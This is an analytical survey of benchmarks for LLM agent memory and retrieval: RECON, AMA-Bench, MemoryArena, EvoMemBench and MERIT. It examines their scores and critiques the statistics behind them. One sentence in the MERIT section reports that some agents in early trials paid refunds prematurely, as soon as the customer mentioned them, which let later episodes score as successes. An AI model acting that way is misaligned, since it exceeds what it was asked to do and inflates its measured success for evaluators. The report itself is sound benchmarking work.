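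The largest gain came from having Claude Opus 4.7 write the notes for a system that keeps them all in one text file. Opus recorded what each fact depended on and rewrote the dependent facts when something changed. The system scored 32%, at about 70 times the usual cost. Opus did not help Mem0, which stores short factual statements that leave out the conditions attached to a fact. The answering model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 60% when its prompt contained only the correct facts.

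### Evidence found, question missed

To separate finding evidence from reasoning about it in RECON, Arya checked whether the retrieval systems had found every log entry a question needed. They had done so for 782 of the 1,414 questions. They answered 20.6% of those correctly, and 1.3% of the other 632.

By these counts, retrieval systems failed about 620 questions when the prompt contained all the evidence and about 620 when it did not. Better search alone would therefore leave at least half of the failures unfixed, and probably far more, because the models would still have to reason correctly from the evidence it found.

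The difference between 20.6% and 1.3% is also not due to retrieval alone. Questions that need few entries are easier to cover and probably easier to answer. Models were instructed to abstain when they could not determine an answer, so many of the failures without full coverage may be sensible refusals. For memory systems, the figures were 16.7% with full coverage and 4.3% without, excluding Mem0 and Mem0-Graph because they paraphrase the entries.

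The eight full-context models had every entry in their prompts but averaged only 14.8%. The two that Arya also used with retrieval averaged 17.8%, close to retrieval's 20.6% on covered questions. Cutting the prompt from about 66,000 tokens to under 10,000 did not make the reasoning much more reliable, even on questions that were probably easier than average.

*The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) attributes 73–84% of errors on three older sets of multi-hop questions to reasoning, a larger share than in RECON. However, it uses a less strict test, which counts retrieval as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text, even if the facts leading to that answer are missing.

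Complete evidence can be almost enough for a model to answer correctly when it is short and its links are explicit. In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) reused MemoryAgentBench's multi-hop questions about replaced facts, on which memory and retrieval systems had scored 7% or less. Their software discarded outdated facts and followed links from the entities in the question, which kept prompts to an average of at most 174 tokens. It selected a complete chain for 291 of 400 questions, and five older models, the smallest with 7 billion parameters, answered 92.8% of those correctly.

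Most of these runs relied on hand-written patterns for the benchmark's very regular sentences. When GPT-4o decided which facts were outdated, accuracy on the shorter lists was about the same. RECON's case files are much harder to convert into such links, and answering its questions takes more than finding the end of a chain.

### What the oracle run removes

Arya also compared accuracy by task, taking the best model in each group. The last column gives the results for people, who answered a separate set of 60 questions:

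| Task | Best full-context model | Best oracle run | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source conflict | 27.8% | 88.9% | 70% |
| Cascade propagation | 18.2% | 81.8% | 45% |
| Chain reconstruction | 18.2% | 77.3% | 58% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 23.5% | 41.2% | 37% |
| Temporal constraints | 20.0% | 33.3% | 78% |
| Temporal facts | 35.3% | 23.5% | 90% |

The model percentages look like results from a small sample. For cascades, 18.2% and 81.8% are 4 and 18 out of 22, and for source conflicts, 27.8% and 88.9% are 5 and 16 out of 18. Every pair of percentages matches whole-number counts out of 15 to 22 questions, with 111 questions in total. Neither the main text nor the appendix mentions a subsample. If there was one, the gaps on the first three tasks are far too large to be chance, but those on the last three are only two or three questions each.

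Arya concludes from the three large gaps that retrieval is the main bottleneck on those tasks, but the full-context models already had all the evidence. The oracle run also gave the models more to read, with prompts of about 79,000 to 95,000 tokens, compared with 65,000 to 68,000 for the same two models with the prose file.

The oracle file mainly changed the form of the material. It states the dependencies explicitly, so the model no longer has to infer from two distant log entries that a fingerprint match relied on a particular mug. The model was also told that every fact it needed was present, which may have made it less likely to abstain. The gap is therefore best read as a measure of how hard it is to extract the structure of a case from prose, which takes both search and reasoning.

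The oracle run is not a true ceiling either. On temporal facts, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged a Score of 0.34 with the graph and 0.46 with the prose. Arya attributes the gap to narrative details that those questions ask about but the graph leaves out. If so, some questions could not be answered from the graph, which was supposed to contain every necessary fact.

Low oracle scores on counterfactual questions also have more than one possible cause. Arya attributes them to a limit on chained inference. However, even an older model, GPT-4o, could trace the dependencies when He and colleagues gave it the complete graph files for RECON's medical and financial cases. Asked which later steps depended on a given one, it listed them exactly in 61 of 64 scenarios and included one extra step in each of the other three.

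He and colleagues also found that this list was enough to answer only 103 of RECON's 186 multiple-choice and counting questions about those scenarios. Software that computed the list scored 0.948 on those 103. The other 83 need more than the list, and some may be hard because they rely on a particular interpretation of a dependency, as with Detective Ruiz's notes.

People answered 63.0% of their questions correctly, 8.4 points above the best oracle run. Arya takes this as a sign that models reason less well from the same evidence. But the people received only the relevant part of the graph and the matching excerpts, while the models had to find that part in the whole file. With 60 questions, the human figure also has a standard error of about six points.

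People and the oracle models differ much more on individual tasks than they do overall. People did best on temporal facts, where the oracle models did worst, and the oracle models were far ahead on cascades. The human figures need some caution because they are supposed to be majority votes on ten questions per task, which can only produce multiples of 10%, yet four of the six figures are not multiples of 10%.

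### Longer chains

For chain reconstruction, Arya also reports accuracy by the number of steps. The oracle run answered every three- and four-step question correctly, but only half of the ten-step questions. At every chain length, the full-context models scored between 0 and 16%, and the retrieval and memory systems scored between 0 and 9%.

If every step had the same chance of success, 50% accuracy at ten steps would imply about 93% success per step and 76% accuracy at four steps. The oracle run did better than that on short chains, so its accuracy must have fallen faster than a constant error rate predicts. Detkov and colleagues found the same pattern with Kimi in ImplicitHop.

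The answer format probably makes the decline steeper. In 144 of the 336 chain questions, the model has to give the complete order, and a single swapped pair makes the answer wrong. Longer chains have more pairs to get wrong, with 3 pairs for three steps and 45 for ten. Arya also does not say how many questions there were at each length. If the figures come from what appears to be a sample of 22 chain questions, each length has only two or three.

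Chain length cannot be the main obstacle for the other systems, because they already fail on short chains. The full-context models' highest accuracy, 16%, would mean a success rate of only about 54% per step if it came from a three-step chain. These systems' accuracy is already so low that extra steps barely reduce it.

Newer models still have trouble with long chains, even when all the facts are in the prompt. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested eight models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families on descriptions of recent scientific papers and their references. The models had to say whether a trail of citations connected one paper to another. When questions required searching paths of 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than random guessing, mostly because they answered "no". More reasoning effort did not reliably help. Tran and Saparov suspect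 that the models often stop searching before they reach the answer.

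## AMA-Bench: questions about an agent's own record of actions

RECON's case files are prose, even where an entry reports a lab result or a bank transfer. A software agent's log instead pairs each action, such as a click or a database query, with its result, called an observation. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether memory systems can answer questions about such logs. With one backbone model, every existing retrieval and memory system tested did worse on average than putting the log in the prompt.

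### How a log differs from a conversation

Much of a log is machine output, such as tables, code, error messages and web page markup. A summary of a conversation can leave out repetition and small talk without losing facts, but a log has little redundancy, and the answer to a question may be one number in a table. The steps in a log also depend on each other. For example, an agent has to pick up a key before it can unlock a door, and once it unlocks the door, every earlier observation that the door was locked is out of date.

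Memory systems designed for conversation can miss all of this. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, Mem0 extracted four facts from a man's introduction of himself, including his job and his dog's name, but none from 15 steps of an agent searching a simulated house. They also found that Mem0 could do much better on logs when they skipped the extraction and stored the raw text.

Models find dense information harder to use, even when the total length stays the same. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of an agent trying to identify a hidden item from clues, with search tools that return long, unfiltered lists. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 answered 68.2% of questions about the clues correctly, but only 25.3% of questions about the tools' output. Questions about the clues required about 540 tokens of the log, while those about the tools' output required 11,400.

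### Real and synthetic logs

The main part of AMA-Bench has 2,496 questions about 208 real logs from six domains:

| Domain | Logs | Average steps | Average tokens | Longest log, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing database queries | 51 | 22 | 6,000 | 10,700 |
| Software engineering | 36 | 103 | 19,300 | 28,600 |
| Using websites | 31 | 25 | 34,300 | 166,300 |
| Games | 30 | 150 | 14,900 | 33,400 |
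| Household tasks in a text simulation | 30 | 130 | 26,300 | 60,700 |
| Open-ended questions that need web and other tools | 30 | 41 | 288,700 | 996,800 |

Annotators with research experience in language-model agents wrote 12 questions for each log, and a second annotator checked them. The questions test four abilities. The examples here come from a log in which an agent tried to star the eight most popular projects on a code-sharing site:

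- **Recall** (839 questions): finding what happened and when, such as the step at which a garbled search query first appeared in the page title.
- **Causal inference** (596): working out what an action required or caused, such as why a keyword search could not reproduce the site's "Most stars" ordering.
- **State updating** (647): following changes, such as the number of matching users at two different steps.
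- **State abstraction** (414): condensing many steps, for example to identify a pointless loop near the end.

In a sample of 720 questions, 72% needed evidence from more than one place in the log, and the average was 3.4 hops.

The other part has 1,200 questions about synthetic logs from TextWorld, which generates text adventures, and BabyAI, where an agent moves objects around a grid of rooms. The logs come in five lengths, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 240 questions at each length. Larger maps and longer chains of tasks produce longer logs. The software that runs these worlds has access to their hidden state, so it can compute the answers and identify the exact steps that contain the evidence.

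Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, graded the answers in both parts. It agreed with human annotators on 92.7% of a sample of 300.

### Scores with the same backbone

GPT-5.2 had the highest score on the real logs, 72.26%, with the log in its prompt. The retrieval and memory systems all used Qwen3-32B as their backbone. These are their percentages of correct answers, with a full-context run of the same model for comparison:

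| System | All | Recall | Causal inference | State updating | State abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA-Agent (Zhao and colleagues' own system) | 57.2 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 53.1 | 47.2 |
| Full context, with long logs cut | 51.8 | 61.5 | 51.8 | 49.0 | 36.6 |
| EMem | 46.1 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 45.1 | 34.2 |
| MemoRAG | 46.1 | 47.1 | 55.0 | 42.6 | 36.6 |
| HippoRAG2 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 50.8 | 44.0 | 35.4 |
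| Embedding retrieval | 42.3 | 48.4 | 49.7 | 35.2 | 30.1 |
| BM25 | 34.4 | 33.0 | 42.6 | 34.5 | 25.0 |
| MemoryBank | 34.0 | 32.3 | 41.0 | 30.1 | 33.3 |
| MemGPT | 33.0 | 32.9 | 44.0 | 28.1 | 25.3 |
| GraphRAG | 32.6 | 30.8 | 39.1 | 31.4 | 28.8 |
| A-MEM | 31.9 | 30.8 | 36.5 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Mem0 | 21.0 | 20.1 | 26.5 | 21.0 | 15.2 |
| SimpleMem | 18.1 | 20.1 | 18.8 | 17.6 | 13.7 |
| Mem1 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 14.3 | 12.1 | 10.8 |

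Three more memory systems scored between 27.7% and 31.2%. Apart from AMA-Agent, only MemoRAG clearly beat the full-context run on any ability, scoring about three points higher on causal inference. MemoRAG uses a compressed memory of the whole log to guide its search.

The full-context run did not always include the full log. Qwen3-32B had a window of 32,768 tokens in this test, and Zhao and colleagues reserved about 4,000 of them for the answer. They cut the middle out of any log that was too long for the remaining space. The database and software logs fit, but the average log in the last domain is about ten times longer than the space available. The full-context run still outscored 15 retrieval and memory systems.

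A large context window did not guarantee a good score either. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts about a million tokens, scored 51.7%, about the same as Qwen3-32B.

The lowest scores in the table may be no better than guessing. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, a Huawei study, that Qwen3-32B answered 21.9% of the questions correctly without any log. Mem0, SimpleMem and Mem1 all scored below that in the original test. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different settings, but these systems' notes seem to have helped very little.

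### What happens as logs get longer

On the synthetic logs, full-context accuracy fell sharply beyond 32,000 tokens, while AMA-Agent's stayed about level up to 128,000. But logs longer than about 32,000 tokens don't fit in the model's window. With a 128,000-token log, the model received only about the first and last 11%, and 43% of the evidence in these logs lies in the middle fifth. The decline mostly reflects this missing text and does not show how well a model with a larger window would reason over the same log.

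Accuracy drops similarly on real logs. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with full context on 630 questions about counts, changes and lists of actions. Its accuracy was 66.0% for logs of up to 24,000 tokens and 45.5% for longer logs, which they also had to truncate.

### Losses from building and searching memory

Zhao and colleagues used BabyAI to find out where memory systems lose accuracy. They first gave the model only the log steps that contained the evidence, in their original form. They then replaced those steps with the memory each system builds from them. Finally, they ran each complete system, which had to find the evidence itself.

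| System | Original evidence | Memory of that evidence | Complete system | Lost at the second stage | Lost at the third stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 46% | 37% | 21% | 9 points | 16 points |
| Mem1 | 46% | 29% | 20% | 17 points | 9 points |
| A-MEM | 46% | 29% | 24% | 17 points | 5 points |
| MemoryBank | 46% | 27% | 26% | 19 points | 1 point |

HippoRAG2, which extracts facts but also keeps their source passages, lost the least when building memory and the most afterwards. MemoryBank's summaries lost so much at that stage that they could lose little more later.

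Zhao and colleagues attribute the losses at the third stage to similarity search, but that cannot explain Mem1's nine-point loss. Mem1 does not search; it keeps one running summary and puts all of it in the prompt. It probably loses points because it has to summarise a whole log instead of a few relevant steps, so the third stage can include further losses from building memory.

The largest loss comes before any memory system is involved. Even when given the right steps, the model answered only 46% of the questions correctly, so a perfect memory system would still have left 54% wrong. BabyAI questions need evidence from about 11 places on average, so much of the difficulty is in combining it.

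This weakens Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the primary bottleneck is memory design rather than the backbone's ability. Their other evidence is that moving from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B raised scores by only 3.8 points on average, while the best and worst memory systems differed by 45 points. But this compares an average gain with the widest gap they found, and both backbones belong to the same family.

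The average also covers large differences between systems. AMA-Agent gained about eight points from the larger backbone, while Mem0 fell from 27.7% to 21.0%. Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of backbones with a retrieval system that selects text without calling a model. Qwen3-8B scored 60.7%, Qwen3-32B 69.8% and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, 78.4%. Changing only the backbone therefore changed the score by up to almost 18 points.

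### How AMA-Agent works

AMA-Agent builds a causal graph. For every step, a language model reads the previous observation, the action and the new observation, then extracts the relevant objects and what happened to them. Directed edges represent causes, and undirected edges connect related objects and states. For example, if an agent has to name the birds in a BBC Earth video, the graph keeps the video, the penguins and the actions that connect them, but not the page's markup.

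To answer a question, AMA-Agent retrieves the five nodes with the closest embeddings and asks the model whether they are enough. If not, the model can fetch neighbouring parts of the graph or write a short program that searches the original log. Its instructions require a program for all counts and complete lists, because five retrieved nodes would give too low a total. In a sample of 200 questions, AMA-Agent used the graph search for 10% and a program for 23.5%.

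The full system scored 57.22%, which is 11.16 points above MemoRAG but only 5.4 above the full-context run. (EMem's published average is slightly higher than MemoRAG's, but its scores on the four abilities imply about 44.7%, not 46.1%.)

Zhao and colleagues removed one component at a time:

- With an ordinary embedding index instead of the graph, accuracy fell to 43%. State updating suffered most, falling from 53% to 36%.
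- Without the two search tools, accuracy fell to 44%. State abstraction suffered most, falling from 47% to 31%.

Both reduced versions scored below the full-context run. The version without the graph did barely better than embedding retrieval alone, at 42.3%. That is surprising if that version could still run programs over the original log, since those programs do not need the graph.

It is also unclear how much the causal links matter. The published prompt for building memory includes instructions to note important steps and copy commands, names and numbers exactly, but none to record causes. Under the prompt for graph search, the model requests steps by number, with a few before or after. The advantage over an ordinary index could therefore come largely from more careful notes.

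AMA-Agent's memory also helped an agent that was still working on its task. Qwen3-32B completed 51.5% of TextWorld tasks with this memory, compared with 47.5% with full context and 37.5% with embedding retrieval. On database tasks, it completed 26.2%, 23.5% and 21.4%, respectively. Across the six systems tested, those that answered more questions correctly generally completed more tasks too.

### Results from other teams

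Zhao and colleagues wrote the benchmark, ran the competing systems and designed the winner, AMA-Agent, so later results from other groups are important. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026), by the developers of a rival system called VISTA, reports scores on the real logs of 75.3% for AMA-Agent, 73.1% for VISTA, 65.1% for EMem, 57.5% for BM25 and 53.6% for Mem0. VISTA's developers had no reason to favour AMA-Agent, so this is good evidence that it beats the other memory systems, though VISTA took only about a quarter of the time AMA-Agent did. The scores are far higher than in the original test, especially for Mem0, so the set-up must have differed considerably.

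By June 2026, AMA-Agent was no longer first on AMA-Bench's *Leaderboard*. A system called HybridFocus had reached 62.46% with the same backbone, compared with 56.91% for AMA-Agent and 51.35% for full context. HybridFocus's lead came mainly from state updating and state abstraction.

Yang and colleagues' results, published in October 2026, raise more doubt about the need for a graph. They ran Qwen3-32B on all 2,496 questions, along with two systems of their own, TM and TallyMem:

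| System | All | Recall | Causal inference | State updating | State abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, original test | 51.8 | 61.5 | 51.8 | 49.0 | 36.6 |
| AMA-Agent, original test | 57.2 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 53.1 | 47.2 |
| Full context, new test | 65.0 | 65.2 | 72.0 | 63.4 | 57.2 |
| TM, new test | 69.8 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 55.3 |
| TallyMem, new test | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 73.4 | 62.8 |

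In the new test, BM25 scored 46.1%, A-MEM 38.8% and Mem0 24.3%, all again well below full context. Both studies cut long logs, so the 13-point rise in the full-context score probably comes from other settings, such as Yang and colleagues having the model reason before answering.

In the new test, full context scored higher on causal inference than on any other ability. Its causal inference score rose from about 10 points below AMA-Agent's published score to about 10 points above it. Yang and colleagues did not rerun AMA-Agent, so its score might have risen too, but the original gap is no longer good evidence that a model needs a graph to follow causes in a log.

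TM is much simpler than AMA-Agent. It leaves the log unchanged and finds steps that are named in the question or share words with it. It then adds nearby steps until it has about 26,000 tokens, and presents them all in their original order. BM25 had only five blocks of up to 2,400 characters, roughly 3,000 tokens in total, which may explain much of its lower score. TM's score may be somewhat too high, because Yang and colleagues developed it on half of the logs they used to test it.

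A model that finds the relevant events must still count them correctly. On 37 questions that required combining more than 100 events, Qwen3-32B answered one correctly with full context and one with TM. Even when the logs fit in the prompt, full-context accuracy fell from 78.9% on questions combining up to 15 events to 32.2% on those combining more. Bertsch and colleagues found the same weakness on the Oolong benchmark.

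In TallyMem, a model specifies which events to count and ordinary software counts them. It answered 18 of the 37 questions correctly. Such questions are rare in AMA-Bench, so the overall gain over TM was only 1.3 points. Yang and colleagues examined 148 TallyMem answers that had been marked wrong and found that 42 agreed with the log. The reference answer was wrong in 29 of those cases, and the judge model had made a mistake in the other 13.

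Other teams have also kept the original log available to the model. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, tested GrepMem on AMA-Bench logs supplied both as a searchable file and as text arriving in pieces. *Vestrum* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to improve the software around a model, including how that software stores and displays a log. The changes raised AMA-Bench accuracy by 12.1 points in one run and 10.0 in another when Gemini 3.7 Flash answered the questions, with the largest gain in state abstraction.

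## MemoryArena: acting on what earlier sessions established

AMA-Bench mostly tests whether a model can answer questions about a finished log. While an agent is still working, nobody tells it which earlier result matters, and forgetting one can lead to a wrong purchase or booking. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduced MemoryArena to test agents in this situation.

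MemoryArena has 701 tasks, which split into about 4,850 sessions. The agent completes one part of the task in each session, and the transcript then leaves its prompt. Information reaches later sessions only through a search index, a memory system or a full-context run. There are four kinds of task:

- **Shopping** (150 tasks): the agent buys six products, one per session, and each has to suit the earlier purchases.
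- **Group travel** (270): one traveller's plan is fixed, and five to eight others join one at a time. They make requests such as a breakfast "within 10% of Rebecca's third-day lunch".
- **Progressive web search** (221): each session adds a condition that the person or thing in question must meet.
- **Mathematics and physics** (40 and 20): experts split derivations from research papers into 2 to 16 questions, and later answers rely on earlier ones.

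### The soundbar and the wall mount

In one shopping task, the agent buys a television in the first session and a compact Sony soundbar in the second. In the third it has to buy a wall mount. The instructions include these rules:

- A soundbar with Dolby Atmos goes with a low-profile mount.
- A compact soundbar goes with an articulating mount and not with a low-profile one.

The agent can't tell which soundbar it bought from the instructions or from general knowledge about wall mounts. With the full history in its prompt, GPT-5-mini noted that the soundbar was compact and bought an articulating mount. With BM25, it received a list of mounts and some compatibility notes but not the record of the soundbar purchase, and it bought a low-profile mount.

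This is the same gap as in the shipping example, where the clerk's question did not contain the ship's name. The current instructions are about mounts, so the search returns text about mounts. MemoryArena's agents also search their memory only once, at the start of each session.

An ICML reviewer objected that this example measures how brittle BM25 is rather than the agent's memory. He et al. replied that a fact is useless to the agent if it can't retrieve it, and that full-context agents, which retrieve nothing, also do badly.

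### Success rates by domain

The first four rows below are full-context runs with different models. The other rows all use GPT-5-mini (which He and colleagues sometimes call GPT-5.1-mini) as the agent. Figures are percentages. In search, mathematics and physics, a task counts as solved if the final answer is correct.

| System | Shopping, products right | Shopping, all six right | Travel, constraints met | Search | Maths | Physics |
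|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 58 | 1 | 52 | 6 | 21 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43 | 0 | 19 | 2 | 13 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76 | 12 | 62 | 7 | 17 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 12 | 44 | 2 | 20 | 45 |
| BM25 | 56 | 0 | 45 | 28 | 18 | 40 |
| Embedding retrieval | 55 | 0 | 50 | 23 | 25 | 50 |
| MemoRAG | 54 | 0 | 50 | 22 | 24 | 40 |
| GraphRAG | 52 | 0 | 51 | 4 | 23 | 60 |
| Letta (formerly MemGPT) | 50 | 0 | 35 | 16 | 11 | 45 |
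| Mem0 | 45 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 18 | 25 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43 | 0 | 24 | 15 | 19 | 25 |
| Mirix | 41 | 0 | 36 | 10 | 18 | 35 |
| ReasoningBank | 27 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 35 |

No system completed any group trip. Scores are much higher on LoCoMo, a 2024 test of questions about long conversations. A 2026 leaderboard published by Mem0, the memory system's maker, lists scores between 88.2% and 96.1% for five systems, including 92.5% for its own. Some of those figures are the vendors' own claims. The scoring rules also exaggerate the gap, because LoCoMo grades one question at a time, whereas a shopping task requires six correct purchases. But even when products were counted individually, Mem0 got fewer than half of them right.

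Some of these failures have causes other than memory. Each shopping session offers five products. Three are compatible with the earlier purchases, and the right one is the best of those three by price or rating. If compatibility is unrelated to price or rating, an agent that remembered nothing and always bought the best of all five would be right in the first session and 60% of the time after that, for an average of 67%. It would get all six sessions right in about 8% of tasks. Only Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat those figures.

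So GPT-5-mini must also be making mistakes unrelated to forgetting. In one case it bought a $19.99 face cream without looking at the other options, one of which cost $13.45. MemoryArena has no run without memory, so its results don't show how many points each system gained from what it remembered.

ReasoningBank probably scored zero in travel because it stores strategies rather than facts. A new traveller says something like "I'm joining Jennifer for this trip" without repeating the destination or dates, so the agent may not have known where the group was going.

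### When the history does harm

Web search is the only domain where retrieval and memory clearly helped. GPT-5-mini answered 6% of the questions with the full history and 28% with BM25 retrieval. MemoryArena attributes the gain to length, since the web search transcripts average 122,000 tokens, about three times as many as in shopping or travel.

Early wrong guesses may matter as much. In the first session of one task, the agent had to find a person whose first degree came from a different university than their later ones. Thousands of people fit that description, and it picked Barack Obama. It then checked whether Obama had named a location and ran 19 searches about Obama and society conventions. Its final answer, given with 95% confidence, was still Obama, although the question was about a researcher who had co-written a paper with a prizewinner in geobiology.

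The last session repeats the whole original question, so an agent could ignore its history and start again. BM25 may have helped partly by not retrieving some of the mistakes from earlier sessions. An agent with no memory might also have done fairly well, but MemoryArena does not test one.

He et al. also report consistent gains from external memory in mathematics and physics. Their table doesn't support this for memory systems, because in both subjects all five scored below GPT-5-mini with the full history. Some retrieval systems scored higher, but with 40 mathematics tasks and 20 physics tasks, the differences could easily be due to chance.

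GPT-5-mini was also fastest with the full context, averaging 74 seconds per session, compared with 90 to 133 seconds with retrieval or a memory system.

### A stronger agent

He and colleagues repeated part of the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and concluded that the comparison between approaches had not changed. In travel, though, it changed a lot:

| System | Travel, GPT-5-mini | Travel, Sonnet 4.6 | Search, GPT-5-mini | Search, Sonnet 4.6 |
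|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 52 | 89 | 6 | 6 |
| MemoRAG | 50 | 47 | 22 | 35 |
| Embedding retrieval | 50 | 42 | 23 | 27 |
| Letta | 35 | 15 | 16 | 23 |
| Mem0-Graph | 24 | 12 | 15 | 21 |

Full context met about the same share of travel constraints as the best retrieval systems with GPT-5-mini, but led them by 42 points with Sonnet 4.6. A stronger agent apparently makes much better use of a complete record of everyone's plans, but can't make up for details that the memory left out. In search, however, Sonnet 4.6 did far better without the full record.

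Even Sonnet 4.6 got only 20% of individual travel plans entirely right and completed no group trip. The group-trip result is unsurprising, because five plans that each have a 20% chance would all succeed only about once in 3,000 attempts. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B met at most 4% of travel constraints, whichever memory method it used. The choice of agent therefore affects this score far more than the choice of memory.

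Two travel examples show how a memory system can help or hurt. Jasmine wanted a breakfast that was priced within 10% of Rebecca's $48 lunch and had a higher rating. Letta supplied a 3,000-character summary containing the price, and the agent found a suitable restaurant at $45. With the full history of 20,000 characters, it chose one at $19. That history is only about 5,000 tokens, so its length hardly explains the error. In the other example, Letta's summary omitted the trip's date and departure city, and the agent searched for a flight from New York in 2026, although the group was leaving St. Petersburg in 2022.

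### Deeper dependencies

Success fell from one session to the next with every method. In search, it fell fastest for full-context runs. In travel and formal reasoning, it fell faster for memory systems than for retrieval, which He and colleagues attribute to condensed notes losing exact values. Later sessions may also be inherently harder, for example when the last question in a derivation is the main theorem.

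A separate analysis of full-context travel runs partly avoids this problem by sorting constraints according to how many earlier choices they build on:

| Earlier choices in the chain | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints met | 48% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 15% |

Each figure counts only cases where the agent had met the earlier constraints in the chain, so earlier mistakes don't explain the decline. Missing information doesn't explain it either, because the whole history was in the prompt. But the agent also failed more than half of the constraints that didn't depend on anyone else's plans, so much of the difficulty comes from the planning itself.

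He and colleagues then gave full-context agents the correct results of all earlier sessions and a short summary of the methods that worked. Success rose by 1.6 percentage points in shopping, 5 in travel, 5 in search and 16 in mathematics. That would bring mathematics to about 42% but search to only 11%, well below BM25's 28%. It is unclear from the paper whether the old transcripts remained in the prompt. If they did, they may have continued to mislead the agent.

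### Tool use with a limited window

EvoMemBench tests agents when the context window is too small for their own recent history. Its 200 tasks involve managing files, controlling a vehicle, trading shares and booking travel. Wang and colleagues rewrote the users' requests to refer back to earlier steps. For example, a user first asks for a "temp" directory and later asks the agent to move a file into "the directory you created". When the prompt exceeds the limit, the software drops the earliest history and keeps the current request and the memory.

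| Success rate | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no memory | 28.5% | 35.5% | 45.3% | 39.5% |
| Best memory method with DeepSeek | 43.0% | 49.5% | 53.1% | 48.0% |
| Gain | 14.5 points | 14.0 points | 7.8 points | 8.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no memory | 50.5% | 65.5% | 66.9% | 62.0% |

AWM was the best method at 64,000 tokens, and ReasoningBank was the best at the other three limits. At 128,000 tokens, six of the 15 methods scored below DeepSeek without memory.

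The 64,000-token column is unreliable because its vehicle-control scores look like a copying error. A success rate on 50 tasks must be a multiple of 2%, but DeepSeek's is 73.2%, compared with 40% at 32,000 tokens and 44% at 128,000. In 17 of 18 rows, the vehicle-control score is identical to the same system's partial-credit score on file tasks. Excluding vehicle control, AWM leads DeepSeek by 8.7 points.

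Choosing the best of 15 methods also inflates the gains. Even if no method had any effect, the best of 15 scores on 200 tasks could be about six points above the true rate by luck. This makes the gain at 128,000 tokens doubtful, but not the gains at 16,000 and 32,000.

ReasoningBank's results don't fit well with Wang and colleagues' suggestion that memory helps most in small windows because it replaces the history that the software drops. The 16,000-token limit hurt DeepSeek's score most in trading, where it was 8%, compared with 40% at 32,000 tokens. ReasoningBank raised the trading score by only 8 points. Its largest gains at 16,000 tokens were 22 points in vehicle control and 18 in travel booking, where a larger window barely helped DeepSeek. It therefore seems to have helped more by adding useful advice than by restoring lost details.

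The two methods that only compress the current interaction, MemAgent and MemoBrain, scored 26.0% and 25.0% at 16,000 tokens, slightly below DeepSeek alone. Wang and colleagues point out that tool calls need exact names and values, which compression can lose.

### Which memory suits which task

In the cross-episode tests, Wang and colleagues ranked the methods within each domain and averaged the ranks. Retrieval had the best average rank in tool use, general memory systems in web search, and procedural memory in household tasks.

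Average success rates, calculated from the published scores, give a somewhat different picture:

| Task | No memory | Retrieval | General memory | Procedural memory | Best single system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 45% | 64% | 54% | 54% | ReasoningBank, 69% |
| Web search | 66% | 71% | 74% | 72% | ReasoningBank, 76% |
| Household tasks | 68% | 75% | 73% | 74% | A-MEM, 82% |

The only large gap between the families is in tool use, where retrieval leads. In vehicle control, BM25 raised DeepSeek's success rate from 36% to 88%. Similar calls and settings recur from task to task, so an old transcript can serve as a worked example. The families differ little in web search and household tasks, though retrieval has the highest household average.

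In each of the three rows, the best single system comes from outside the winning family. These systems are ReasoningBank, which is procedural, and A-MEM, a general memory system. In tool use, ReasoningBank also needed far fewer tokens per task than BM25 (about 80,000 compared with 203,000), though more than the 56,000 DeepSeek needed without memory.

### MERIT: with and without memory

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduced MERIT, which centers on the control missing from MemoryArena, and reported results from 23,440 scored episodes. Agents handle customer support, IT operations or personal assistance. For example, a customer and the agent might agree on a $40 refund, but the customer asks to wait. In a later episode, they change the amount to $25. In a third, the customer asks for the agreed refund without naming the amount, and the agent succeeds only if it pays $25.

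Software checks that the required value appears nowhere in the final request or the starting data. In early trials, some agents paid refunds as soon as the customer mentioned them, so later episodes counted as successes. Mishra and Mishra now count a success only if the agent performs the action during the final episode.

Without memory, GPT-4.1-mini solved none of the tasks that depended on an earlier episode, but 83–100% of the others. With memory, it solved 55–100% of the dependent tasks that needed one unchanged fact. These are the results when the fact had changed, averaged over the three domains:

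| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Summary, rewritten after each episode | 100% | 97% | 93% |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 90% | 97% | 91% |
| Embedding retrieval | 72% | 58% | 48% |

Embedding retrieval was also erratic. Haiku scored 95% in IT operations and 30% as a personal assistant. GPT-4.1-mini scored 45%, 90% and 75% on three versions of the same customer-support test. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 also did worse with embedding retrieval in customer support, scoring 75% compared with 100% with a summary, a fact store or the full history.

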